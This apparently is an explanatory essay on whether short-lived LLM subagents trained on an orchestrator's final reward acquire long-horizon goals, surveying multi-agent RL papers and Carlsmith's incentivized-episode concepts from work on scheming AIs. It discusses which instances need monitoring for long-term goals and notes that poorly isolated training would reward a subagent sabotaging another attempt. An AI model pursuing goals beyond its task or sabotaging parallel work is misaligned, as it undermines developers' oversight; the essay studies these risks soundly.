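# Whether a short-lived subagent trained on the orchestrator's final reward acquires the orchestrator's horizon

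## What does it mean to train a short-lived subagent on the orchestrator's final reward?

Many systems built on large language models now split a long task among several model instances. One instance, the orchestrator, manages the whole task and assigns pieces of it to the others, called subagents. Each subagent works on its piece, returns a report for the orchestrator to act on, and stops. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models orchestrate, defines such a system as having a single orchestrator, subagents that it creates during the task, and work done in parallel. Some developers train these teams with reinforcement learning, which uses a score for the result to adjust how the model behaves in future. A subagent may then exist for two minutes, while the score that shapes its behaviour arrives hours later and depends on what the orchestrator did in between. It is not obvious whether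 such a subagent learns to work towards the end of its own short job or the end of the whole task.

In the example used throughout, an orchestrator spends three hours repairing a large program that crashes on certain inputs. An hour in, it starts a subagent to find the faulty file and allows it four turns, each consisting of one model output and any tool results. The subagent searches the code for the error message, opens one file, then another, and on its fourth turn reports that the fault is in the file that parses dates, then stops. The orchestrator rewrites that file and changes three others that depend on it. Two hours after the subagent's report, an automatic test suite runs, and the task gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails.

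### The terms

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into probabilities for what it does next. In a language model, the rule lies in the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the other terms to language models in the usual way. The state is the history of the interaction so far, an action is a stretch of generated text such as an answer, a code edit or a tool call, and a trajectory is the full alternating sequence of states and actions. A reward is a number attached to an action or a trajectory. Training runs the policy many times, scores the results, and adjusts the weights to make actions that went with high scores more likely.

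The return of an action adds up the rewards that follow it. Often it includes a discount, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the orchestrator takes 300 more steps between the subagent's report and the tests. A final reward of 1 then adds only about 0.05 to the return of the report if the discount factor γ is 0.99, but adds the full 1 if γ is 1. A steep discount could therefore make the final reward have little effect on a subagent's training, even where that reward formally applies to it.

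Many training recipes for language models have no such discount. They let the model attempt the same task several times, then calculate each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Every token in the attempt, from first to last, gets the same advantage. If two of four repair attempts pass the tests, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failing ones get −1. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is the default in most of the multi-agent papers surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026).

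An episode is one complete pass through a problem, from the starting state to the point after which no more reward can come. A transcript is the text record of one instance's work: its prompt, its outputs, and what the tools returned. For an agent that works alone the two usually coincide. In the repair task they come apart, because the subagent's transcript has four turns while the reward closes a process that also takes in the orchestrator's transcript and those of any other subagents. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has separate names for the two readings of "episode", the incentivized and the intuitive.)

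A subagent keeps no memory of its run after it ends. In an ordinary system of this kind, the weights stay fixed during a run, and whatever the instance finds out is kept in its transcript, which serves as input for each new token. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a subagent as a tool call with four parts: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The subagent works only from the instruction and context that the orchestrator picked for it, and it returns a short summary, relevant files, and error messages if something failed. The instance that found the date parser never learns whether the tests passed, and the next subagent starts from a fresh context. Training changes the weights that later instances will use, so they behave differently without recalling anything from earlier runs.

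Some systems reuse their subagents. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a subagent that has finished a task returns to a pool, keeps its trajectory, and becomes a reviewer when it is next idle. Because it goes on working within the larger task, it is not short-lived in the sense that matters here.

### Who learns, and from which score

The simplest choice is to train the orchestrator alone. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents, called executors in the paper, stay frozen and are treated as part of the environment, like a compiler or a search engine. A complete attempt scores 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, with added rewards for low cost and for well-formed, executable plans. If a test suite passed, training would make the orchestrator more likely to send out a file-finder but would not change the file-finder itself.

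The agent swarm in Moonshot AI's Kimi models follows the same pattern. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes subagents that run on fixed earlier checkpoints (saved states of the weights), and the optimization excludes their trajectories. The team wanted to avoid the instability that tends to come from training all the agents at once, and the problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. The final answer can be correct even if some subagents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. Kimi's undated help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the design to a football team whose coach learns while the players keep the skills they came with. Another Kimi help page, *Agent Swarm*, directs users to the newer K3 Swarm model and still gives the same training method.

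However, freezing the subagent during training doesn't determine which weights it uses afterwards. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Coordination* that a developer may use the updated checkpoint for both roles once training is over. The deployed subagent then runs on weights that reinforcement learning trained on whole tasks, and only in the orchestrator's role.

Other developers score each subagent separately. In *EvoDS* (2026), a system for automated data science, a rule checks whether the subagent solved its assigned subtask, and that result alone determines how training reinforces the subagent's trajectory. The manager, which acts as the orchestrator, gets a reward for the quality of the final solution, with a further term for the subtasks and penalties for using too much context and too many turns. For the file-finder, a checker would compare the file named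 in the report with the file that actually contained the fault, and the score would not depend on what the orchestrator did next.

*MarsRL* (2025) gives a reason to prefer local scores. It trains a solver, a verifier and a corrector that work in sequence. If the solver is right, the verifier wrongly reports errors, and the corrector still ends up with the right answer, a reward for the final answer reinforces the verifier's mistake. The system has no orchestrator, but the same problem applies to systems that have one. A local score avoids this but requires a reference answer for every role. Programmers often have a test suite to check the final result, but much less often have a list of which file causes each bug.

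Training a short-lived subagent on the orchestrator's final reward means reinforcing it according to the outcome of the whole task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *General learned delegation by clones*, do this in a system called SELFCEST. A root agent has one special tool, which starts clones that have the same weights as the root but separate contexts. The clones work on subproblems and return their results, and the root combines these into an answer. The same reward drives the update for the root and the clones. It is 1 if the root's answer is correct and 0 if not, minus penalties for excessive length. The update excludes any clone that returns no answer the software can parse.

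This training would reinforce all four of the file-finder's turns if the tests pass and discourage all four if they fail, even if the file-finder named the right file and the orchestrator broke something else an hour later. Li and colleagues illustrate this case with a clone that computed correctly but received a negative advantage because its root had failed. Their setup has the same structure as the repair task, but the tasks are arithmetic, mathematics and question answering with at most ten turns of tool use, so the score arrives much sooner after a clone stops.

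Some methods combine local and final scores. The subagents in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) receive a weighted sum of scores for valid output format, the correctness of the main agent's answer, and how well the subagent carried out its subtask. Wu and colleagues gate the final reward with a judge model that labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports cannot receive a negative advantage, harmful reports cannot receive a positive one, and neutral reports receive the team's advantage unchanged. Under both methods, the subagent's training signal still depends on later events. With Wu and colleagues' gate, for example, a helpful report on the date parser earns a positive advantage only if the tests eventually pass.

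The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes the reverse of the Kimi design, in which developers train search subagents while the main agent stays frozen. In one case, the subagent's reward is 1 if the frozen main agent answers correctly when given the documents the subagent found.

Wu and colleagues directly compared these approaches on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. All runs started from one checkpoint with 72.50% accuracy. Accuracy was 70.39% after training the orchestrator alone, 71.00% after giving every agent the same final advantage, and 73.49% with the gated version. These differences are small, but the share of subagent reports that the judge model rated helpful changed more, falling from 27.11% to 21.15% under the ungated final reward. This suggests that a plain final reward can make subagents worse at their job, although the orchestrator was learning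 at the same time and may have been writing worse instructions.

### How common each arrangement is

Zhang says that training the orchestrator with frozen subagents takes the fewest resources and is the most common regime in practice. His survey covers 84 works up to 4 May 2026. He tags 10 of them as using a shared team reward, 15 as using a hybrid of several kinds of reward, and 4 as using individual rewards for each agent. The category does not apply to 33, and the rest use more specialised rewards. Zhang picked the works by hand and warns against treating the counts as estimates for the field. The tags also cover every sort of team, including agents that debate as equals, so the 10 works with a shared reward can't all be counted as examples of SELFCEST's arrangement. Training subagents on the final reward has several published examples but is probably not the usual method.

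Much less is public about commercial products. OpenAI's Codex runs software agents in parallel and Anthropic's Claude Code starts subagents, but Zhang found no disclosure from either company of whether it trains this coordination by reinforcement learning, let alone which reward a subagent would get. Kimi is the only industrial system in his collection whose maker describes training the orchestrator this way, and Kimi's subagents are frozen. So it is unclear from public information whether the subagents in Codex or Claude Code have ever learned from a final reward.

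### Three horizons

"How far ahead is the subagent trained to act?" runs together three quantities that can differ for one and the same subagent.

The horizon of the reward is the latest moment at which events can still change how training reinforces an action. One can determine it from the training code without looking at the model's behaviour. If the file-finder gets a subtask reward, the horizon ends with its report, because nothing later affects the score. If it gets the final reward, the horizon extends to the tests, two hours after the subagent has stopped. A frozen file-finder has no reward horizon, because training does not reinforce its actions.

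The horizon of the behaviour is the length of time between the agent's actions and the results they actually serve. Suppose the file-finder uses part of its last turn to warn that three other files depend on the date parser. The warning adds nothing to the assignment, which was to name the faulty file, but it would help the orchestrator edit those three files later, so the behaviour's horizon would extend beyond the file-finder's own run. An agent trained on the final reward may not show such behaviour, because naming the right file is often the best thing a file-finder can do to help the tests pass. In those cases, an agent that serves only the assignment and one that serves the tests will write the same report.

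The horizon of the goal is how far in the future the agent's intended results lie, including in situations unlike training. The warning about dependent files might be a habit that training reinforced, which the subagent keeps up even when its instructions make clear that nobody will touch the other files. Or the subagent might give the warning because it aims to make the tests pass. It should then leave the warning out where it is useless, and it might take steps nobody asked for, such as repairing the file, where those would do more to make the tests pass.

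Whether the subagent acquires the orchestrator's horizon therefore depends on whether we mean the horizon of its reward, its behaviour or its goal. Its reward has the orchestrator's horizon by construction, wherever the final score enters the update on the subagent's tokens. Whether its behaviour does depends on whether taking account of what happens after its report increases the reward in the training tasks, and on whether training finds that increase. Even if both its reward and its behaviour have the orchestrator's horizon, its goal may not, because subagents whose goals have very different horizons could behave the same way in training.

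The claim at issue is that short-lived subagents are myopic, meaning that an instance that runs for four turns and keeps no memory is indifferent to what happens after its run. If this is true, a developer could split a three-hour task among dozens of such instances and would need to monitor only the orchestrator for long-term goals.

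## Does the final reward reach what the subagent did?

The file-finder stops two hours before the test suite runs, but the test result can still affect how training changes it, because training takes place after the attempt is over. By then the training software has a record of every run and can apply the final reward to any token in it. If the aim is to maximize the expected final reward, the standard method applies that reward to the subagent's tokens as well as the orchestrator's, as Li and colleagues show for SELFCEST.

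### The gradient for the whole task

Li and colleagues treat the orchestrator and its subagents as one decision process, which ends when the whole task ends. The state consists of the orchestrator's transcript so far, the transcripts of the subagents still at work, and a pointer to the run producing text. An action is one token from that run. To start a subagent, the orchestrator writes a particular string of tokens. A scheduler then moves the pointer to the new run, and moves it back when the subagent returns its report. The process then continues with the orchestrator's next token.

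Let τ stand for everything that all the runs write in one attempt at the task. The probability of τ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over the runs i and over the tokens t within each run:

log p(τ) = Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Here π is the policy, aᵢₜ is a token, and hᵢₜ is the text in run i's context just before that token. For the file-finder, h contains its instructions and the files it has opened, but nothing the orchestrator does later. Tool results also have probabilities, but these do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out in the next step.

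Training tries to raise J, the expected value of the final reward R(τ). Changing the weights changes J by making some trajectories likelier than others. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the direction that raises J fastest is

∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)] = E[Σᵢ Σₜ R(τ) ∇log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)]

Each term ∇log π is the direction of weight change that makes one token more likely in its context, and R(τ) multiplies every term. If the tests pass, the multiplier is 1 both for the token the file-finder used to name the date parser and for the orchestrator's final edit. The formula is the same even if a run ended before the reward arrived.

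Policy-gradient methods often leave out rewards that arrived before an action, because the action cannot have influenced them. Here the only reward comes at the end, so this removes nothing.

The derivation also works if the subagent has its own weights. The gradient for those weights then contains no orchestrator terms, and the subagent's terms are still multiplied by R(τ). In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained half of their teams with one set of trainable weights shared by all roles and half with a separate set for each role. Every role got the final reward in both halves.

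### What a report is worth

One attempt multiplies the file-finder's tokens by one outcome. Over many attempts, the outcomes that follow a given action average out to its value:

Q(h, a) = E[R(τ) | h, a]

This is the expected final reward, given what the subagent had in its context and what it wrote next. The average covers the rest of the subagent's run, every step the orchestrator takes afterwards, the work of any later subagents, and whatever their tools return.

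Suppose the tests eventually pass in 60% of attempts where the file-finder names the right file, and in 10% of attempts where it names a wrong one. The two reports then have values of 0.6 and 0.1, and training pushes strongly towards the right one. Now suppose the orchestrator learns to double-check the named file and to search again if the fault isn't there. The values might become 0.6 and 0.5. The file-finder's job hasn't changed, but its mistakes now lower the expected reward much less, so training pushes less strongly against them.

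Zeng and colleagues found a small case of this in one of their coding teams. The workers left out the marker that closes a block of code, which made their answers invalid. The agent that wrote the final answer put the marker back, so the final reward never penalized the workers for the omission.

The reward horizon of a subagent trained this way therefore extends to the end of the task, so what happens after its report helps determine what it learns. The subagent may still learn little from any one attempt.

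### One group of attempts

GRPO replaces R(τ) with the advantage. When two of four attempts succeed, every subagent gets +1 if its attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four attempts to compute (a×b + c×d)×e×f for large numbers. In the second attempt, one clone got a×b + c×d wrong and another computed e×f correctly. A third clone multiplied the two results correctly, but the answer was wrong because one of the inputs was wrong. All three clones received a negative advantage. In the third attempt, a clone also computed e×f correctly, but received a positive advantage because the rest of the attempt went well.

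The training signals on the two correct computations of e×f roughly cancel out, while nothing offsets the −1 on the faulty sum in the second attempt. A crude signal can therefore still be right on average. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so a subagent that behaves identically in all four attempts gets no net push. Training changes it only where differences in its behaviour correlate with differences in the final reward.

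In another example from Li and colleagues, clones computed the three main terms of a long expression correctly, but the last clone added them up wrongly. The other three attempts in the group succeeded, so the rewards were 1, 1, 1 and 0. This gives each successful attempt an advantage of about +0.58 and the failed one about −1.73. The correct clones in the failed attempt are penalized heavily, but similar clones in the other three attempts receive credit that adds up to the same amount. Li and colleagues saw no significant effect on the policy from failures of this kind, and think this partial cancelling is probably why.

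The opposite error, rewarding a clone that failed, did more damage. In the first of the four attempts at (a×b + c×d)×e×f, a clone got stuck in a loop, and the root started a replacement that found the answer. A plain final reward would have given the looping clone +1.

### Baselines, difference rewards, gates and discounts

Researchers have several ways to make this signal less noisy. Most of them don't change the horizon, though better credit assignment might seem to make credit more local and so shorten it.

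A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before it multiplies the gradient terms. If the baseline b depends only on what came before the action, it leaves the average update unchanged, because

Σₐ π(a | h) ∇log π(a | h) b(h) = b(h) ∇Σₐ π(a | h) = b(h) ∇1 = 0

The baseline only reduces noise. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as an imperfect baseline, but its two flaws don't affect which events count. The mean includes the attempt's own reward, which shrinks the average update by a quarter in a group of four, and dividing by the standard deviation gives some tasks more weight than others.

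A more precise baseline would be the average value of everything the subagent might have written at that point. Suppose the file-finder currently names the right file 80% of the time. If the right name has a value of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1, the baseline is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the right name has an advantage of +0.1 and a wrong one −0.4. To use this baseline, a developer needs a critic, a second model that estimates the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Li and colleagues decided against one because it would have to handle a varying number of runs and long token histories. A good critic could score the file-finder's report before the tests run, so luck in the orchestrator's later work wouldn't affect the score, but the score would still be a forecast of whether the tests will pass.

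Difference rewards compare the actual outcome with what would have happened without the subagent's contribution:

D = R(τ) − R(τ without the subagent's work)

D is 1 if the tests pass with the file-finder's report but would have failed without it, and 0 if they would have passed anyway. This distinguishes a useful subagent from a lucky one, but to compute D exactly, the developer has to replay everything the orchestrator did after each subagent's report. In the repair task, each replay is two hours of work. This is probably why explicit counterfactual credit is rare. Zhang found only one work that estimates it for individual messages. The final reward appears twice in the formula for D, so the horizon stays at the end of the task.

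A gate multiplies each subagent's advantage by a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues tested three gates. The hard gate is 1 if the clone returned an answer that the software could parse and 0 otherwise. The soft gate starts from a score of 5, subtracts 3 points each for a missing return marker, an unfinished run and a truncated answer, and turns the result into a weight. The use-based gate is 1 if the clone's answer reappears in the root's final reasoning.

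Gates introduce bias because they exclude some clones based on what they wrote, so the average update no longer points in the direction that raises the expected final reward fastest. The hard gate leaves the looping clone out of training, so the clone isn't penalized for looping. A clone that passes the gate still gets the full advantage of the whole attempt, so its horizon is as long as before. With the use-based gate, even whether the clone is included depends on text that the root writes after the clone has stopped.

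The gate that Wu and colleagues use is harder to classify, because a judge's verdict on the subagent's own report limits the direction of the update. If four equally helpful reports had team advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, the gate would change these to +1, 0, +1 and 0, since it removes negative advantages from helpful reports. The sum would rise from 0 to +2, which is the kind of effect a subtask reward would have. However, the size of each update still depends on how the attempt ended. The gate also leaves the updates for neutral reports unchanged. The judge treats any verdict with confidence below 0.8 as neutral, and after this training it still labelled about 59% of the reports neutral.

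Discounting is the one technique here that can effectively shorten the horizon. In the repair task, a factor of 0.99 leaves about 0.05 of the final reward for the file-finder's report. A factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.00000000000002, so the test results have almost no effect on the file-finder's training. SELFCEST's gradient contains no discount, and if a developer adds one, normalizing the rewards can undo it. If the delay is the same in all four attempts, the file-finder's discounted rewards at a factor of 0.99 are 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1 again. If the delays differ, the discount gives larger advantages to successful attempts in which the orchestrator finished sooner after the report.

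To cut the horizon reliably, a developer has to change the reward itself, as Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, do. Their agents can start subagents, which can start further subagents. Each agent's reward is

own success + λ × (average success of the subagents it started)

where success means solving the assigned subtask and λ sets the weight of a bonus for delegating well. Neither part depends on what the agent above does with the result. In a crafting game a program can check each subtask exactly, and for questions about very long documents the system relies on a judge model. The baseline is the average final reward of other attempts at the same task, so final outcomes do enter every subagent's update, but only outcomes that the subagent could not have influenced. Gandhi and colleagues also allow for tasks in which nobody can check the subtasks.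 The success of the whole task then stands in for the subagent's own success, and the long horizon returns.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) builds on this method and adds scores from rubrics that the model writes itself. It claims to have evidence that splitting up tasks, solving them and evaluating the results each need their own training signal. If so, a single final reward trains at least some of these skills poorly.

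### How little an early subagent may learn

Gandhi and colleagues prefer local rewards partly because success on the whole task may be rare early in training. If an untrained team passes the tests 5% of the time, about 81% of groups of four attempts contain no success. Every reward in such a group is 0, so every advantage is 0, and a file-finder that named the right file in all four attempts learns nothing from them.

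Even when some attempts succeed, the final reward may provide little information about the subagent's work. Suppose an early orchestrator nearly always breaks something, so a report that names the right file raises the pass rate only from 1% to 3%. It would take about 100 attempts with each kind of report for the difference in pass rates to be as large as its standard error. With the earlier pass rates of 10% and 60%, one or two attempts of each kind would be enough. A subtask reward that checks the file name would show the difference at once, however bad the orchestrator was.

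Training updates the weights after every batch, without waiting for those 100 attempts, and many of the updates reflect luck more than anything the subagent did. The effects of luck would cancel out over enough attempts if the policy stayed fixed, but each update changes it. A run of bad updates can damage a skill that the whole team needs, after which most attempts fail and there is even less to learn from.

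Something like this seems to have happened in SELFCEST. The model was small, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the main task was arithmetic with up to ten operations on whole numbers up to about ten million. Li and colleagues did eight training runs without any gate. In five, performance stayed worse than before training, and the model lost its original ability to make tool calls. The other three were severely unstable, with sudden drops in reward.

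The best final accuracy over four runs was 0.86 with the hard gate, 0.73 with the soft gate and 0.40 with the use-based gate. The untrained model working alone scored 0.68 on arithmetic, so training with the use-based gate may have been worse than no training. In theory, this gate comes closest to measuring what a clone contributed, but it credited clones whenever the root independently produced the same content.

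These numbers come from the best of four runs, which hides how much the runs varied. The cap of 1,024 generated tokens probably cut off more clones than a higher cap would have, and the hard gate removes cut-off clones. A penalty based on the longest clone also added noise to the reward, because one rambling clone lowered the score of all the others.

Still, the hard gate removes only clones with no usable answer, and that was enough to make training stable, even though correct clones in failed attempts still got a negative advantage. Li and colleagues report that without the gate, incoherent clones caused accuracy to collapse at the next training step. So the worst problem was probably that successful attempts reinforced broken output, and penalizing correct clones seems to have mattered less.

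Once the method was stable, training on a mixture of mathematics problems raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.83 on arithmetic and from 0.50 to 0.57 on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems. Accuracy stayed at 0.47 on AIME, a harder competition, but the system used less than half as many tokens as before. In a separate experiment on MuSiQue, where answering a question means combining facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.51. The root and the clones share weights and learned together, so these gains don't show how much the clones improved at their own jobs.

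### Other teams trained on a shared reward

Zeng and colleagues gave every role the final reward without a gate and did not see the same collapse. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and code, using Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and two ways of assigning weights. Each of the 36 combinations, at its best checkpoint, beat the same team before training.

Their closest match to the repair task is a team in which an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a candidate solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer. On mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the team's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 55.5% with separate weights and to 52.3% with shared weights. With separate weights, the share of the workers' own answers that were correct also rose, from 26% to 40% after 280 training steps, although the workers finish writing before the synthesizer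 produces the answer that determines their reward.

The reward was nonetheless very noisy. Averaged over checkpoints, about 36% of rewarded worker outputs were wrong, on both mathematics and code. On mathematics, where workers often hit the length limit, 26% of their cut-off outputs were still rewarded because the attempt succeeded. A model trained alone on the same problems had reached 49% by the time the workers reached 40%.

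A control run by Zeng and colleagues suggests that the noise did not create that gap. In a voting team, where three agents answer independently and a fourth combines their answers, they scored each voter on its own answer instead of the team's. The voters still fell short of the model trained alone, and their accuracy still declined late in training. The shared reward did widen the gap late in training.

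Two differences could plausibly explain why these teams improved when SELFCEST's ungated runs failed, though nobody has compared the setups directly. Zeng and colleagues fix the workflow in advance, so it doesn't depend on the model retaining the ability to make tool calls. Each of their workers also attempts the whole problem, so a good worker answer is almost a good final answer, and the final reward tracks the worker's performance much more closely than it would for a clone that multiplies two numbers. Their results may therefore overstate how well the final reward trains subagents with narrow subtasks. Zeng and colleagues also trained each combination only once and used no tools or long tasks.

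Their measurements show that the way the training code averages the loss can also weaken the signal, regardless of luck. When all roles share weights, the code averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so a token in a long output counts for less than one in a short output. Workers write long solutions, and synthesizers often write short answers. In the largest mathematics team of this kind, the workers made three of every five model calls but contributed only 5% to 15% of the gradient. After Zeng and colleagues corrected for length in one of the voting teams, it made most of its gains in 136 training steps instead of 281. A developer could therefore give subagents the full final reward but barely train them on it because of a default setting in the code.

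Wu and colleagues provide the least encouraging result for a plain shared reward. Their subagents search the web over many steps, which is closer to the file-finder's work than answering a mathematics problem in one go. The share of helpful reports dropped under the shared reward. When Wu and colleagues trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen, the share was 27.42%, about where it started, which suggests that the orchestrator didn't cause the drop. Harmful reports rose from 12.89% to 13.84% under the shared reward, but fell to 11.21% with frozen subagents. The reward did reach the subagents, but it probably reinforced the wrong behavior in some of them.

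## Where does the subagent's episode end?

A developer reading the training logs might well call the file-finder's transcript an episode, although its final reward depends on tests that run two hours later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Carlsmith introduced two concepts of an episode that distinguish these endpoints.

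The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of activity, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivized episode depends on how the training works. It starts at a given action and covers the period whose consequences training directly pressures the model to optimize. A consequence counts only if it happens before a gradient update and affects that update. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, an incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because there are no updates after 1 July, but it can be much shorter.

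The file-finder's intuitive episode is its transcript, which covers a few minutes. If it is trained on the final reward, its incentivized episode runs from each of its actions to the tests. The final rewards of other attempts, which Gandhi and colleagues use as a baseline, don't extend the episode, because the file-finder can't influence them.

Carlsmith warns that people easily mistake one kind of episode for the other. A language model reuses its computations on early tokens when it predicts later ones, so errors on later tokens also change how it processes the early ones. The model can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens, but someone who calls the prediction of a single token an episode might conclude that it never does. Treating the subagent's transcript as the limit of its training would be a similar mistake.

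### Actions that share a reward

Alex Mallen's essay *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026, is about the motives that training might produce. It defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. This definition doesn't refer to time, and an episode need not match a transcript.

One transcript can contain two episodes, as in Mallen's example of a model that does some work, then checks it for mistakes and gets a separate reward for the check. An episode can also span many transcripts, as in SELFCEST, where Li and colleagues train the root and its clones on one global task reward. In the repair task, the file-finder's episode would contain its own four turns, everything the orchestrator does, and the turns of any other subagents that receive the final reward.

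This set includes the orchestrator's first hour of work, which the file-finder could not affect because it did not exist yet. Carlsmith's incentivized episode covers only the time after an action. If the test result is the only reward, though, the episode ends at the same point under both definitions.

The two definitions can disagree if a developer mixes rewards. Suppose half of the file-finder's reward comes from a check of the file name and half from the tests. The file-finder then shares only part of its reward with the orchestrator, so Mallen's definition doesn't give a clear boundary. He notes that reward on the episode is ill-defined when rewards arrive at several points. On Carlsmith's definition, the episode still ends at the tests, even if they make up only 1% of the reward. The length of an incentivized episode is therefore weak evidence of how strongly its later part affects training.

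### Early and late subagents

The length of a subagent's incentivized episode also depends on when the orchestrator starts the subagent. If a subagent starts five minutes into the three-hour repair, the episode for its first action lasts two hours and 55 minutes, nearly as long as the orchestrator's. The file-finder's episode lasts about two hours. A subagent that checks the formatting ten minutes before the tests has an episode of ten minutes.

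The same is true of the orchestrator's actions. If it makes its last edit one minute before the tests, that edit has an incentivized episode of one minute, although the orchestrator has been running for almost three hours. The file-finder's search for the error message has a much longer episode. So how long an instance runs is a poor guide to how long its episodes are.

If all the subagents share weights, both ten-minute episodes and episodes of nearly three hours update the same weights. Measuring these lengths in calendar time can also be misleading. If the tests waited overnight in a queue, the file-finder's episode would grow by many hours under Carlsmith's definition, but Mallen's set of actions would stay the same.

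### Why the next task is outside the episode

Suppose the program stays in a shared workspace, and the orchestrator has to repair another fault in it the next morning. The file-finder could use one of its four turns to write a map of the code for whoever works there next. The map might help a great deal the next day, but the file-finder would have one fewer turn to find today's fault.

Under an ordinary final reward, training would discourage the map if it made today's tests less likely to pass. The file-finder can affect tomorrow's task, but tomorrow's test result only affects how training reinforces tomorrow's actions.

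Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that simple policy-gradient methods train the agent to take the 1, even though the same weights act every day and an agent that always gave would receive 10 a day instead of 1.

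Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a dilemma of this kind with smaller payoffs. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting adds ½ to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so each update used only the immediate reward. The policy was a single number that fixed the probability of defecting.

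With REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, the agents almost always learned to defect. To see why, let p be the probability that the agent cooperated on its previous move. The expected rewards are then

E[r | cooperate] = p − 1

E[r | defect] = p − ½

Defecting yields ½ more reward than cooperating, whatever p is. Past cooperation raises both rewards equally, so it works like a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged.

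This also answers a doubt that Carlsmith raises. An agent that inherits a good day may get much more reward than it expected, and he wonders whether the surprise would reinforce the policy that led to the good day. The surprise instead reinforces whichever action the agent takes that day. That choice doesn't depend on the inherited luck, so these effects cancel out on average.

The same reasoning applies to the map of the code. Suppose four attempts at tomorrow's repair all start from a workspace that contains the map. The map may improve all four, but GRPO compares them only with each other, so a benefit they share equally cancels out. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to write the map is present, because maps improve performance over time, but hidden from this learner, because training wouldn't teach it to write maps even with unlimited experience.

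A developer could extend the episode to include the next task by giving ten repairs a single score. The map would then receive the same reward as the repairs it helps, and its incentivized episode would run until the last event that could change the score.

A badly isolated training environment can extend the episode by accident. Suppose four attempts at one repair use the same server, and two pass, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1. If a subagent in one of those two attempts makes the other fail, the advantage of its own attempt rises to about +1.73. What happens in one attempt then affects the gradient for another, even though they don't share a reward, and training favors sabotage. Giving each attempt its own copy of the environment prevents this.

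### Learning methods that did produce cooperation

A discount factor of 0 did not always lead to defection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, with each action's value estimated as the average reward it had earned so far. The agent usually took the action with the higher estimate, but took a random action 10% of the time.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agents cooperated around 80% to 90% of the time because their successive moves were correlated. An agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly records the reward for cooperating after cooperating, which is 0, and the reward for defecting after defecting, which is −½. If nine out of ten recorded moves matched the move before, cooperation would average −0.1 and defection −0.4. Defection would look better if every combination of previous and current move were equally common, because it would average 0 and cooperation −0.5.

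Krueger and colleagues got this result by giving the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and setting its previous move to cooperation. Without this kind of initialization, the agents always learned to defect. Once they had learned to cooperate, however, cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

Cooperation also appeared under population-based training, which selects among whole agents. This method trains many agents in parallel. After a set number of steps, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and varies settings such as the learning rate. The agents often cooperated when populations were large and the intervals between selections were short, even though each agent's own updates still used a discount factor of 0.

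Selection has this effect because it compares agents with different histories. An agent that cooperates with probability p earns (p − 1)/2 per step on average, which is −0.05 if it cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 if it cooperates 10% of the time. REINFORCE compares two actions by the same agent, so the benefit of past cooperation is the same for both and cancels. Selection copies the agent that has the benefit, along with the tendency to cooperate that produced it.

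Krueger and colleagues suspected that selection led agents to cooperate both through its longer timescale and through the correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. To test the timescale alone, they replaced the selection step with an outer REINFORCE step that used the total reward over one or more moves. Agents cooperated only if that total covered more than one move. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected after every move, which fits the correlation explanation. Results with Q-learning showed that correlation could be enough without any outer loop.

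Something similar could happen with language models. Suppose a developer trains several candidate models, lets each work for a week in its own persistent workspace, and keeps the one that repairs the most faults on the last day. A candidate whose subagents left good maps early in the week would have an advantage that day. The developer might then select for map-writing even though the gradient updates never reinforced it.

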